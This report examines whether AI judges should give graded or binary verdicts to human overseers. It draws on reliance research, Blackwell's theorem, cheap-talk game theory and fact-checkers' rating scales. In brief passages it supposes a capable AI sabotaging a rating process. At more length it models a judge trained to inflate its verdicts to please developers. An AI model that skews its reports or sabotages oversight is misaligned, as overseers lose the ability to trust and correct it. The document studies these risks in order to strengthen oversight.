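# Graded and binary verdicts when AI judges report to human overseers

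## AI judges, human overseers and the verdicts between them

An AI judge is an artificial intelligence system that examines a claim or other piece of work and reports a verdict to a person, the overseer, who can accept, check or overrule it. A journalist who gets the answer "false" from a fact-checking program is an overseer, and so is a programmer who reads an automated review of new code before adding the code to a product. Most AI judges today are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, and a judge's designers can choose the form of its verdict. A binary verdict has two possible values, such as true and false, or pass and fail. A graded verdict has three or more values in order, such as false, half true and true, or a score from 0 to 10. The choice may affect how far the overseer relies on the judge, how many of its mistakes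 the overseer catches, and whether the stated grades match how often the claims turn out true.

Here, "judge" always refers to the AI. Psychologists who study advice use the word differently when they speak of a "judge–advisor system". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a version of this system in which the human is the judge and the AI gives the advice.

### Where people use AI judges

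On the social network X, users who doubt a post can reply to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the network's AI assistant, posts an answer underneath. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. The median answer arrived after 59 seconds. Among the 24,439 posts in their final sample that had an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and abstained on the remaining 2.1%.

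Those four categories are the researchers' own. Grok writes a short text rather than a label, so Wack and Warren had a second model, Anthropic's Claude, sort the texts. When two people sorted a sample of 100 by hand, they agreed on 84. Nearly all the disagreements, between the people and with Claude, were over whether an answer was mixed or took one side. A user reading the text has the same difficulty, and often has no source to check, since only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

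Other AI judges examine the output of AI systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Google DeepMind to check single sentences from the answers of Gemini, the company's language model. The judge splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a rating. Paid raters then see some or all of this material and decide for themselves whether the sentence is accurate. Developers can use such ratings to train, evaluate and monitor a model.

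An overseer can be asked whether to rely on the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim is true. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a series of claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents that they could open. The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, though, people often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research.

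A further use is scoring against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that people write in advance. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of how well language models answer questions about pancreatic cancer, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-5. It awards points for essential information and deducts points for wrong or contradictory statements:

score = (points awarded − points deducted) ÷ (maximum possible points) × 100

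An answer that earns 14 of 20 possible points and loses 3 for an error scores 11 out of 20, or 55%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, checks each answer against up to 30 criteria and marks each one as met or not met. A graded total can thus combine many binary verdicts. An overseer who receives only the total cannot see which criteria the answer failed, and two answers that both score 55% may have failed different ones.

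### More output than people can check

The simplest reason to use an AI judge is that there is too much material for people to check. The Online News Association's *Case Study* of the German magazine Der Spiegel describes a fact-checking department that is among the largest in the world but still cannot check every article the magazine publishes in a day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports that more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use its AI tools daily. In one two-hour podcast, the tools found the passage on vaccines that needed a fact-checker's attention.

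AI systems have added to the volume of work that people have to review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced an AI code reviewer in March 2026, reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year. Reviewers were skimming many proposed changes that they should have read closely. The new tool uses several AI agents to look for bugs in each change, discard false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The share of proposed changes at Anthropic that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but a person still has to approve each change. Agents that act on their own make the review problem worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, and includes AI-assisted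 oversight among the ways to cover the rest.

Hiring more people would help with the volume of work, but not with work that is too hard for them to judge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a legal contract. Someone who would never find the flaw in the whole document may recognise it quickly once a second AI has pointed to the few lines that contain it.

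Researchers call the general project scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" for this second, harder problem, because "scalable" can also mean just spreading oversight across many inputs. Researchers have developed elaborate protocols, such as debates in which two AIs attack each other's answers before a human. Simpler arrangements, in which an AI gives a verdict to a person, are already common, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known documented case of a leading AI company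 using the elaborate protocols in production.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that people want help from AI where human expertise is scarce or unreliable, yet they need human judgement to find out whether the AI is reliable there. An overseer in that position may know little more than that the judge is right most of the time. Two biases then push the overseer towards accepting the judge's verdict: automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

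Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep a human overseer even if the AI judge is more accurate on average: people may still do better on particular cases, nobody can settle what humans want without asking them, and a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage the rating process. The law is another reason. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present. For one large class of high-risk systems, the Act's obligations now begin on 2 December 2027.

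### One claim, four reports

An AI judge might check the hypothetical claim "The council closed half of the city's libraries last year" and find that the council closed three of twelve and shortened the opening hours of four more. The judge could report its verdict in four ways.

- "False."
- "Mostly false."
- "32 out of 100."
- "False, 70% confident."

The overseer learns from "false" that the claim fails, but not how badly. "Mostly false" suggests that part of the claim is right, in this case that some libraries did close, so an overseer who wants to correct the claim rather than delete it has a reason to look for that part. The score of 32 lets the overseer rank this claim below one that scored 41, or set a threshold of 50 and treat everything under it as false. Setting such a threshold turns a graded verdict into a binary one, which is called collapsing. But the overseer also needs to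 know what the score measures. A middle grade like 32 could mean how much of the claim is right, the probability that the claim is true, or something else.

"False, 70% confident" gives a binary verdict rather than a graded one, along with the judge's estimate of the probability that the verdict is correct. If that confidence is accurate, about three in ten such verdicts are wrong. It therefore makes sense for the overseer to check whether the claim is false at all, rather than look for a part of it that is true. Degree of truth and confidence can vary independently, so a judge may be certain that one claim is half right but unsure whether another is wholly false.

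A verdict's granularity is the number of distinct values it can take. "True or false" has a granularity of two, a newspaper's scale might have six, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101. Adding a confidence figure gives the overseer more to read but doesn't change the verdict's granularity.

Scores and confidence figures help overseers decide which verdicts to check, even though the overseer's final action is often binary. An editor prints a claim or cuts it, and a programmer accepts a change or sends it back. Suppose an editor has 200 verdicts and time to check 20. If 80 are "false" and 120 are "true", the editor can only guess which of the 80 to check. With scores, the editor can start with the verdicts nearest the dividing line between true and false, or, with confidence figures, with those that have the lowest confidence.

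In a code review example from Anthropic, an engineer submitted a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The AI reviewer marked it as critical because it would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer later said that they would not have caught the problem alone. The rating helped because it was correct, but ratings also draw attention away from issues marked as less serious, so a human may never read about an error that the judge has marked as "trivial".

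### Reliance, error detection and calibration

Overseers rely on a verdict when they act on it, whereas trust is an attitude. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) adopt a standard definition of trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers can count how often people follow advice, but they cannot observe trust directly, so they usually ask people about it.

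Trust in a system and reliance on it can differ in practice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. A rater with forty claims to check before lunch may accept verdicts from a judge she thinks is mediocre. Raees and Papangelis observe that someone may also come to trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever having assessed its advice. A survey in which overseers report more trust in graded verdicts would therefore not show whether they use them any better.

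Overseers can rely on an AI judge too much or too little. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the two failures misuse and disuse. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the judge when it is right. Many researchers define over-reliance as accepting a wrong output, but people also make mistakes without help. Jain and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, under which overseers over-rely if, on cases where the judge is wrong, they do worse with its help than they would have done alone. This report uses the stricter definition from here on. Both definitions depend on whether the judge was wrong, which can be unclear for a graded verdict. If the right score for a claim was 45 and an overseer accepts a 32, it is not obvious that the 32 was an error.

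Error detection is how well an overseer finds the judge's wrong verdicts. It is hard to measure outside an experiment because the errors overseers miss go unrecorded. Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure could be low because the findings are nearly always right or because engineers seldom bother to dispute them.

Calibration describes the judge's reports, not the overseer's behaviour. A judge is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that verdicts given with 70% confidence are correct about seven times in ten. Calibration is harder to define for grades that are not probabilities.

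An invented example shows how far these outcomes can differ. A judge gives true-or-false verdicts on 100 claims and gets 80 right. Two equally skilled overseers receive the verdicts. One is wary and in effect ignores them, so her results are the same as if she had worked alone. The other trusts the judge and usually follows it.

| | Wary overseer | Trusting overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
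| Wrong verdicts overruled (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 74 | 82 |

The trusting overseer makes more right decisions than the wary one, and more than the judge's own 80. But he catches fewer than half as many of the judge's errors as she does, and he over-relies on the judge, since he would have got 14 of the 20 claims the judge got wrong right by himself. The wary overseer under-relies on it, rejecting 20 correct verdicts. He lets through eight more errors than she does, while she rejects sixteen more correct verdicts than he does, so she is the better overseer only if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection, as it often will in safety work. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among human raters, who corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had AI assistance,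 even where their overall accuracy went up.

Good calibration alone would not have helped either overseer. Suppose the judge had attached "80% confident" to each of its 100 verdicts. It was right about 80 of them, so the figure would have been exactly calibrated, but neither overseer could have used it to tell which 20 to check.

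## The argument that finer verdicts help, and what it assumes

The case for graded verdicts starts from the fact that an overseer who receives "probably false" can treat it as "false", but one who receives "false" cannot tell whether the judge would have chosen "probably false" on a finer scale. The overseer can therefore ignore the extra detail when it isn't useful and decide as they would have with a binary verdict. So a rational overseer, meaning one who knows how often each grade is wrong and picks the action with the lowest expected loss, never does worse with the finer report.

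### Blackwell's ordering

The statistician David Blackwell gave this argument a general form. What he called an experiment is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. An AI judge qualifies, with the grade as the signal and the truth of the claim as the unknown fact. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, counted experiment A as more informative than experiment B if every result that someone can achieve with B is also achievable with A, whatever the decision and whatever each mistake costs. One way to show that A is more informative is to find a recipe that turns A's signals into B's:

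ν = μQ

Here μ is a table of how often true claims and false claims receive each of A's signals, ν is the same table for B, and Q is the recipe. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, has an example that can be restated in terms of verdicts. Suppose true claims get "true" 60% of the time, "unsure" 30% and "false" 10%, while false claims get "true" 10% of the time, "unsure" 30% and "false" 60%. The recipe keeps each "true" and "false" and replaces each "unsure" with one or the other by coin toss. True claims then get "true" 75% of the time and "false" 25%. No recipe can recover the three-value report from the two-value one, because the two-value report doesn't show which verdicts came from a coin toss. Reducing a scale to two values with a cutoff is a simpler recipe of the same kind, because it needs no coin toss.

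Blackwell proved in 1951 that if such a recipe exists, A is at least as informative as B. He also proved the converse for cases where the unknown fact has only two possible values, such as whether a claim is true or false. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) noted that in these cases the comparison depends only on two kinds of error, which for an overseer are rejecting true claims and accepting false ones.

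### Two hundred claims

Suppose an AI judge sorts 200 claims into four grades, and the truth later comes out.

| Grade | Claims | In fact true | In fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Probably true | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Probably false | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| False | 40 | 2 | 38 |

Collapsing the four grades into two at the midpoint gives 120 claims marked "true" and 80 marked "false". An overseer who follows these labels accepts 16 false claims and rejects 16 true ones, for 32 errors. An overseer who sees all four grades but has no time to check anything makes the same decisions, and so the same errors, because most "probably true" claims are true and most "probably false" claims are false.

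Finer verdicts do make a difference once the overseer can check some of the claims. Suppose the overseer has time to check 40, and a check always shows whether a claim is true. With the binary report, it is best to check claims from the 80 marked "false", where one in five verdicts is wrong. Checking 40 of these finds 8 errors on average and leaves 24 in the report. With the graded report, the overseer checks the 40 "probably false" claims, corrects all 14 errors among them and leaves 18. Jain and colleagues similarly used a judge's confidence to decide which claims to send to human raters.

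Grades also help when some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a false claim does three times as much harm as rejecting a true one, a claim is worth accepting only when the chance that it is false is below one in four. With the binary report, the overseer can do no better than follow the labels, for a total harm of 16 × 3 + 16 = 64. With the graded report, the overseer also rejects the "probably true" claims, 30% of which are false, and the total falls to 4 × 3 + 28 + 14 + 2 = 56. The overseer then makes 48 errors instead of 32, but most of them are rejections of true claims. If the overseer can also check 40 claims, the gap widens, with a lowest expected harm of 48 for the binary report and 28 for the graded one.

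A binary report could have matched the figure of 56 if its designer had set the threshold just below "true". But an overseer for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad would then have made 48 errors rather than 32. Much of the value of grades is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance how bad each kind of mistake will be for each overseer. If the designer does know, and nobody has time to check anything, a binary verdict with a well-placed threshold is as useful as a graded one.

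The argument also applies only if the binary verdict comes from collapsing the graded one. In practice a designer would often just ask the judge for "true" or "false", and its answers might not match the collapsed grades. Blackwell's ordering may then not rank the two reports. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) points out that the ordering is demanding and leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. If the judge, asked directly, accepted 12 of the 80 false claims and rejected 18 of the 120 true ones, it would make 30 errors before any checks, two fewer than with the grades. But with 40 checks the overseer would be left with about 22 errors, against 18 with the grades. Neither report is better for every overseer, and only testing the judge both ways can show which one suits a particular overseer.

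### Five assumptions

Even for collapsed verdicts, the claim that finer reports never hurt depends on five assumptions about the judge and the overseer.

1. Each grade has one definite meaning.
2. The judge applies the grades consistently.
3. Each grade corresponds to a stable frequency of true claims.
4. The overseer uses the grades well.
5. The judge reports sincerely.

The assumption that each grade has a definite meaning is the easiest to take for granted. Like the score of 32 for the library claim, "probably true" could describe a claim that is partly right or one that the judge is unsure about. Binary verdicts have this problem too, since the judge still has to call a partly right claim true or false. But the case for a finer scale rests on its middle grades, which are the most ambiguous.

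Consistency is doubtful because a language model can grade the same claim differently from one run to the next. Blackwell's result still holds under this random variation, since noisy grades are at least as informative as the same grades collapsed into two verdicts. But the variation can eliminate the benefit of finer grades. If the judge in the example had divided its 120 accepted claims between "true" and "probably true" at random, and its 80 rejected claims likewise, the error rate would be about 13% in both accepting grades and 20% in both rejecting ones. Forty checks would then leave 24 errors whether the report was graded or binary.

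The overseer usually learns from past claims how often each grade is wrong, and these error rates can change when the topic changes or the developer updates the model. A finer report can then do harm, because it leads the overseer to act on distinctions that no longer hold. Suppose the earlier overseer, for whom accepting a false claim is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, gets a new batch in which only 4 of the 40 "probably true" claims are false, not 12. Going by the old rates, the overseer still rejects all 40, for a total loss of 12 + 36 + 14 + 2 = 64. With the binary report, the overseer would have accepted them, for a total loss of 8 × 3 + 16 = 40.

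Overseers may also misuse accurate grades. Blackwell's theorem assumes that people follow Bayes' law, the rule for how far evidence should shift a probability. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example, recast here in terms of claims. A person starts out thinking that a claim is as likely true as not. Accepting it gains 20 if it is true and loses 30 if it is false, while rejecting it gains and loses nothing, so accepting has a positive expected gain only when the probability of truth is above 60%. A three-grade report gives probabilities of 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%, each a third of the time. Merging the top two grades leaves a report with two probabilities, 0% and 75%.

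This person is cautious and moves only halfway from 50% to the probability the report warrants. With the binary report, 75% becomes 62.5%, still enough to accept the claim. With the finer report, the middle grade of 62.5% becomes 56.25%, and the person wrongly rejects the claim. The average gain falls from 5 with two grades to about 4.6 with three. The loss is small, but it shows that extra detail can hurt. Whitmeyer proves that, among people who distort probabilities in any systematic way, Bayes' law is the only rule under which more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

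Someone who under-reacts in this way is never worse off than with no report, but over-reaction is more dangerous. If the evidence warrants 56.25% and the person moves to 62.5%, they accept a claim they should have rejected, and lose 1.875 on average each time. A middle grade gives people an extra chance to make either mistake. Engineers face the same problem when they add a "possible danger" level to an alarm.

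### When the judge gains from a skewed verdict

All of this assumes that the judge reports what it finds, which training could undermine. For instance, a company might train a judge partly on the approval of the developers whose systems it assesses, and so reward it for making claims look better than they are.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced economists' standard model of communication between parties with different interests. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver has to act on the sender's message. Such messages are called cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the receiver cannot verify them.

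In the simplest version, which economists call the uniform-quadratic case, the merit of a claim is a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge sees m exactly and sends a message. The overseer then chooses a number y, such as how much weight to give the claim. The overseer's loss is (y − m)², so the overseer does best when y = m. The judge's loss is (y − m − b)², where b is the judge's bias, so the judge does best when y = m + b.

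Exact scores cannot be stable in this setting. With a bias of 0.1, a judge that sees a merit of 0.40 gains by reporting 0.50 if the overseer takes scores at face value. Once the overseer learns to subtract 0.10, the judge gains by reporting 0.60, and each further correction gives it a reason to inflate again. Broad grades can be stable, because moving up a whole grade would raise the overseer's response further than the judge wants. Suppose that "low" means 0 to 0.3 and "high" means 0.3 to 1, and the overseer responds to each grade with its midpoint, 0.15 or 0.65. For a claim of merit 0.25, the judge wants a response of 0.35. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, the judge has no reason to inflate the grade. The boundary between the grades has to be at 0.3 because, for a claim of that merit, both responses are equally far from the judge's ideal of 0.4.

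The same reasoning fixes the boundaries for any number of grades. If a grade runs from one boundary aᵢ₋₁ to the next, aᵢ, the judge must be indifferent between the two neighbouring grades at aᵢ. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, derives the condition:

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

In other words, each grade must be wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest of N grades has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since w has to be greater than zero, N grades are credible only if

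2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of 0.1 supports two grades, because N = 2 gives 0.4 and N = 3 gives 1.2. A bias of 0.05 supports three, and a bias of 0.01 supports seven. At 0.25 or above, not even a binary verdict is credible. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 values, and all of them can be credible only if the bias is below about 0.00005. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

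A longer scale does not raise the limit on how many distinct grades the judge can convey. The labels carry no meaning of their own in the model, and Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk* that the sender could use the names of football teams. A judge with a bias of 0.05 and a 100-point scale would in effect have three grades, each with many synonyms. Within the limit, more grades are better for both the judge and the overseer. By Jiang's formula, the overseer's expected squared error at that bias is 0.083 with no report, 0.023 with two grades and 0.016 with three. So the model supports the case for graded verdicts, but only up to the number of grades that the judge's bias allows.

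The grades also cover unequal ranges of merit. With a bias of 0.05, the lowest grade covers claims of merit 0 to 0.13, the middle one 0.13 to 0.47, and the highest everything above 0.47. If a judge leans towards approval, its lower grades are more precise than its top grade.

### How far a trained judge fits the model

Once training is finished, a judge does not adjust its messages as overseers learn to discount them. Crawford and Sobel's sender, by contrast, picks each message with the receiver's response in mind. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, explains that a sender who can commit to a reporting policy in advance makes more outcomes possible than cheap talk allows, and a fixed judge is committed in roughly this sense. Its developer can run it on claims with known answers and publish how often each grade is wrong. Inflation alone then does little harm, because if 30% of "probably true"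 claims turn out false, an overseer can use that figure whatever the label suggests. However, the published figures cannot separate claims that the judge has given the same grade, and they are useful only if the judge behaves the same way outside the tests.

Training could still produce strategic adjustment if the rewards depend on how overseers respond. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning (training by reward), concludes that an informative code will last through training only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour. On that view, Crawford and Sobel's limit should apply to trained judges too.

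Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced the strategic sender with a simple learning program that tries messages and repeats those that work well. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. With no bias, the program learned to convey at least 98% of the useful information, even when it started from meaningless messages. With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, it never settled on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. It used a single message for the highest values, but for lower values it kept inflating its messages and their meanings kept shifting. Even so, at any moment those lower messages revealed the value almost fully, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

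So the formula for N poorly predicts how many grades a reward-trained judge could usefully convey. But the result depends on a receiver who always knows the program's current code. Human overseers would be slower to notice that "probably true" had changed meaning, and Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who lags would get less information. Their program is also far simpler than a language model, and they have not yet run the experiment with people.

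Cheap talk also assumes that the overseer cannot check anything and that the judge faces no penalty for a false report. Many AI judges supply quotations or links that an overseer can check, and training can penalise grades that turn out wrong. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies cases between cheap talk and fully verifiable evidence. A second judge can also help. Wolitzky describes cases in which two biased senders both report the exact truth because the receiver responds to any disagreement with an action they both dislike. These remedies are weakest when claims are too hard for people to check, because neither the overseer nor the training process can then recognise a false report. The cheap-talk model therefore best fits the claims that scalable oversight is meant for, where the overseer most needs the judge.

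Overseers will seldom know how biased a judge is, or whether it is biased at all. Investors have the same problem with stock analysts, some of whom gain from a high share price. Jiang summarises a 2003 analysis by Morgan and Stocken in which investors cannot tell which analysts are biased, so bad news remains credible but good news does not. An overseer who suspects a judge of leniency has the same reason to believe "false" more readily than "true", and to use more of the available checks on claims the judge has approved.

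## What "half true" can mean

Graded verdicts help an overseer only if each grade has one meaning, and middle grades often have several. A judge that reports "half true" may have found one false detail in an otherwise true claim, or it may have found no evidence. The overseer should respond differently in each case.

### Seven findings behind one label

All of the invented claims below could receive the same middle verdict.

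| What the judge found | Example | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Some parts are true and others false | "The council closed three libraries and two swimming pools." The libraries closed, but both pools are open. | Keep the true part and correct or cut the rest. |
| A figure is nearly right | "The bridge cost £50 million." It cost £47 million. | Replace the figure, or decide that the gap doesn't matter here. |
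| The claim is true but misleads by omission | "The hospital cut its waiting list by 2,000." It did so by no longer counting some patients. | Add the missing context. |
| Evidence is missing | "The mayor planned the sale before the election." No record shows when the planning began. | Search further, ask whoever made the claim, or hold it back. |
| Sources conflict | "The march drew 10,000 people." The organisers counted 10,000 and the police 4,000. | Compare how each source got its figure, and give both if neither is clearly better. |
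| The judge is unsure | "The contract lets the landlord raise the rent every year." The judge has the contract but cannot tell how two clauses interact. | Ask a lawyer. |
| Several judges disagreed | "The new rules ban street food." Three judges answered "true" and two "false". | Read their reasons, since they may have understood "street food" differently. |

The judge already has the relevant facts about the libraries, the bridge and the hospital, so another search would waste the overseer's time. For the mayor's sale, a search is the most useful thing the overseer can do, and rewriting the claim would be premature. Omissions are the easiest to mishandle, because an overseer who compares the hospital claim with the hospital's own figures will find that they match and may conclude that the judge made a mistake.

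The causes of a "half true" verdict can overlap. Conflicting sources may leave a judge unsure, and judges may disagree because only one of them detected an omission. A numerical score hides the cause just as a label does. If five judges each answer 1 for true or 0 for false, and three answer 1, the average is 0.6, the same score a single judge might give a claim that is clearly 60% right.

### PolitiFact's six ratings

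The best-known graded scale in journalism is the Truth-O-Meter, which the American fact-checking site PolitiFact has used since 2007 to rate political statements. The definitions below paraphrase those in *Principles of PolitiFact*, by the site's founder (Adair, 2013).

| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
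| Half True | Partially accurate, but omits important details or context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

The definitions mention partial accuracy and omission, but none of the other five findings. The definitions have also changed. In *Behind the Meter* (Adair 2007), a Half True statement was accurate but left out important details or context, whereas by 2013 it was defined as only partially accurate. PolitiFact also renamed the next grade down, from Barely True to Mostly False, but kept its meaning. *Introducing, Mostly False* (Selby 2011) explains that readers had complained that the old name gave too much credit to deceptive statements. One reader quoted by PolitiFact thought "Barely True" implied that at least 50% of the information was accurate, although the definition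 mentions no percentage.

No definition covers a figure that is nearly right, so editors decide such cases by precedent. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*, the reporter Jon Greenberg recalls how PolitiFact rated a claim Donald Trump made about polling numbers. The Washington staff leaned towards Mostly False, but an editor in Florida argued for Mostly True because the number was not wildly wrong and did not mislead, and the others agreed.

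FactCheck.org uses no ratings and would handle near misses differently. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* quotes Brooks Jackson, FactCheck.org's former director, on a senator's claim that a majority of Americans were conservative. In the relevant poll, 40% described themselves that way, more than chose "moderate" or "liberal". PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson would have called it false and added that conservatives were the largest of the three groups, so an editor would know to correct the word "majority".

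The scale has no place for missing evidence either. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim, which pushes unsupported claims towards the bottom of the scale. In April 2021 Snopes, another fact-checking site, rated as "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX took a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difference to timing, but PolitiFact had no "unproven" rating to give even if its editors had found the evidence equally thin. Asked whether the site might add one, Greenberg told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that changing the scale would be "a big deal".

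In Adair's 2007 account of PolitiFact's process, the reporter recommends a rating, then at least two and usually three senior colleagues read the draft and meet by phone. They decide the rating together and occasionally change the recommendation. Ballotpedia reports that Lucas Graves, a researcher who later sat in on 25 of these meetings, found that two of three panellists had to agree, though they strongly preferred unanimity and usually reached it. Readers can't tell from the rating whether the vote was split.

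CJR's *How 'half true' happens* (2012) describes a meeting about a claim by Nikki Haley, then governor of South Carolina. Haley had said that "President Obama and his National Labor Relations Board" sued Boeing. In fact the board had filed a complaint, which called the company to a hearing rather than to court, and Obama had not filed it himself. The editors worked through a checklist:

- Is the claim literally true?
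- Is there another way to read it?
- Did PolitiFact contact the speaker?
- How did it rule on similar claims?

According to the American Press Institute, PolitiFact had adopted questions of this kind before the 2012 election, partly because outsiders thought it sometimes relied too much on context. The editors agreed that Haley's claim was not literally true, but that "sued" could be shorthand and that a president might reasonably be held responsible for the board's actions. They rated the claim Half True. That label covered both a loosely used word and a doubtful attribution, and an overseer who received only the label would not know to correct either.

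### Labels for missing and conflicting evidence

According to Penn State, Snopes uses a five-point scale from True to False, plus labels outside it, such as "Outdated", "Miscaptioned" and "Satire". Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* explains that a one-word answer can mislead when a topic is nuanced, and that each rating applies to the exact wording of the claim.

The middle rating on Snopes's scale is "Mixture", which means that a claim has significant elements of both truth and falsity. Nur Ibrahim (2022) used it in *Was Biden a 'Full Professor' at the University of Pennsylvania?* "Mostly False" means that the primary elements of a claim are false but some ancillary details may be accurate. LaCapria (2018) used this rating in *Was a Russian Woman 'Embalmed Alive' with a 'Formalin Drip'?* Under this definition, the rating depends on the importance of the false parts rather than their number.

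An overseer who sees "Unproven" knows that the problem is the evidence. But the definition printed with Snopes' *Did 200 Nebraska Farmers Remain Silent at Auction* covers both inconclusive and self-contradictory evidence, so the overseer doesn't know whether to look for more sources or compare the ones already found. Snopes keeps the label off its truth scale, while Voice of San Diego, a local news site, lists "Unfounded", its label for insufficient evidence, between "A Stretch" and "Misleading". Anyone who reads that list as a scale will think an unsupported claim is slightly truer than a misleading one.

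AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset for testing automated fact-checkers, separates missing from conflicting evidence. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked. Annotators gave each claim one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Earlier datasets typically had only the first three. The fourth was necessary because real sources can legitimately disagree about an event. It also covers claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed.

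These labels are not grades, since "not enough evidence" is neither truer nor less true than "conflicting evidence". A designer therefore cannot reduce them to a binary verdict by setting a threshold.

Annotators needed a rule for claims that nothing directly contradicts. A failed search counts against such a claim only if the search would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. "Shakira is Canadian" counts as refuted because so much information about the singer is available that a Canadian connection would almost certainly have turned up. The claim that a COVID-19 curfew was Kenya's first nationwide curfew since independence should be labeled "not enough evidence", because records of an earlier one might never have reached the internet.

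Several of the seven findings still share a label or go unrecorded. The fourth label combines conflicting sources, which the overseer should compare, with misleading omissions, which need added context. Annotators who were unsure about a claim had to choose "not enough evidence", so in some cases that label reflects only the annotator's doubt. The labels also don't record disagreement between annotators. When two annotators reached different verdicts, new annotators repeated the work, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed.

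The two middle labels are also rare, applying to 14.6% of the 500 claims in the development set. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several automated fact-checkers on those claims, and the best gave the right label 75.2% of the time. A program that never used either middle label could in principle score 85.4%, so overall accuracy on this dataset is a poor measure of whether a judge can tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

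### Splitting a claim into parts

When a middle verdict means that some parts of a claim are true and others false, the judge can split the claim and give each part a binary verdict. PolitiFact usually gives a compound statement a single rating for its overall accuracy instead, which its principles allow. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) found 279 such ratings among 858 randomly chosen fact-checks.

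In one of these, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans needed mental health care, that Iowa had only 64 public beds for it, and that the numbers were similar across the country. PolitiFact rated the whole statement Mostly True. Nieminen and Sankari judged the part about millions of Americans to be entirely true. But Iowa had two beds per 100,000 people, compared with 11.7 nationally, so the comparison with other states looked doubtful.

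Developers of AI judges call the smallest parts atomic claims, meaning statements that each contain one piece of information. Min and colleagues (2023) popularised the approach with *FActScore*, a method for measuring the accuracy of biographies written by language models. It splits a biography into atomic claims, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the share that the encyclopedia supports:

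score = supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims

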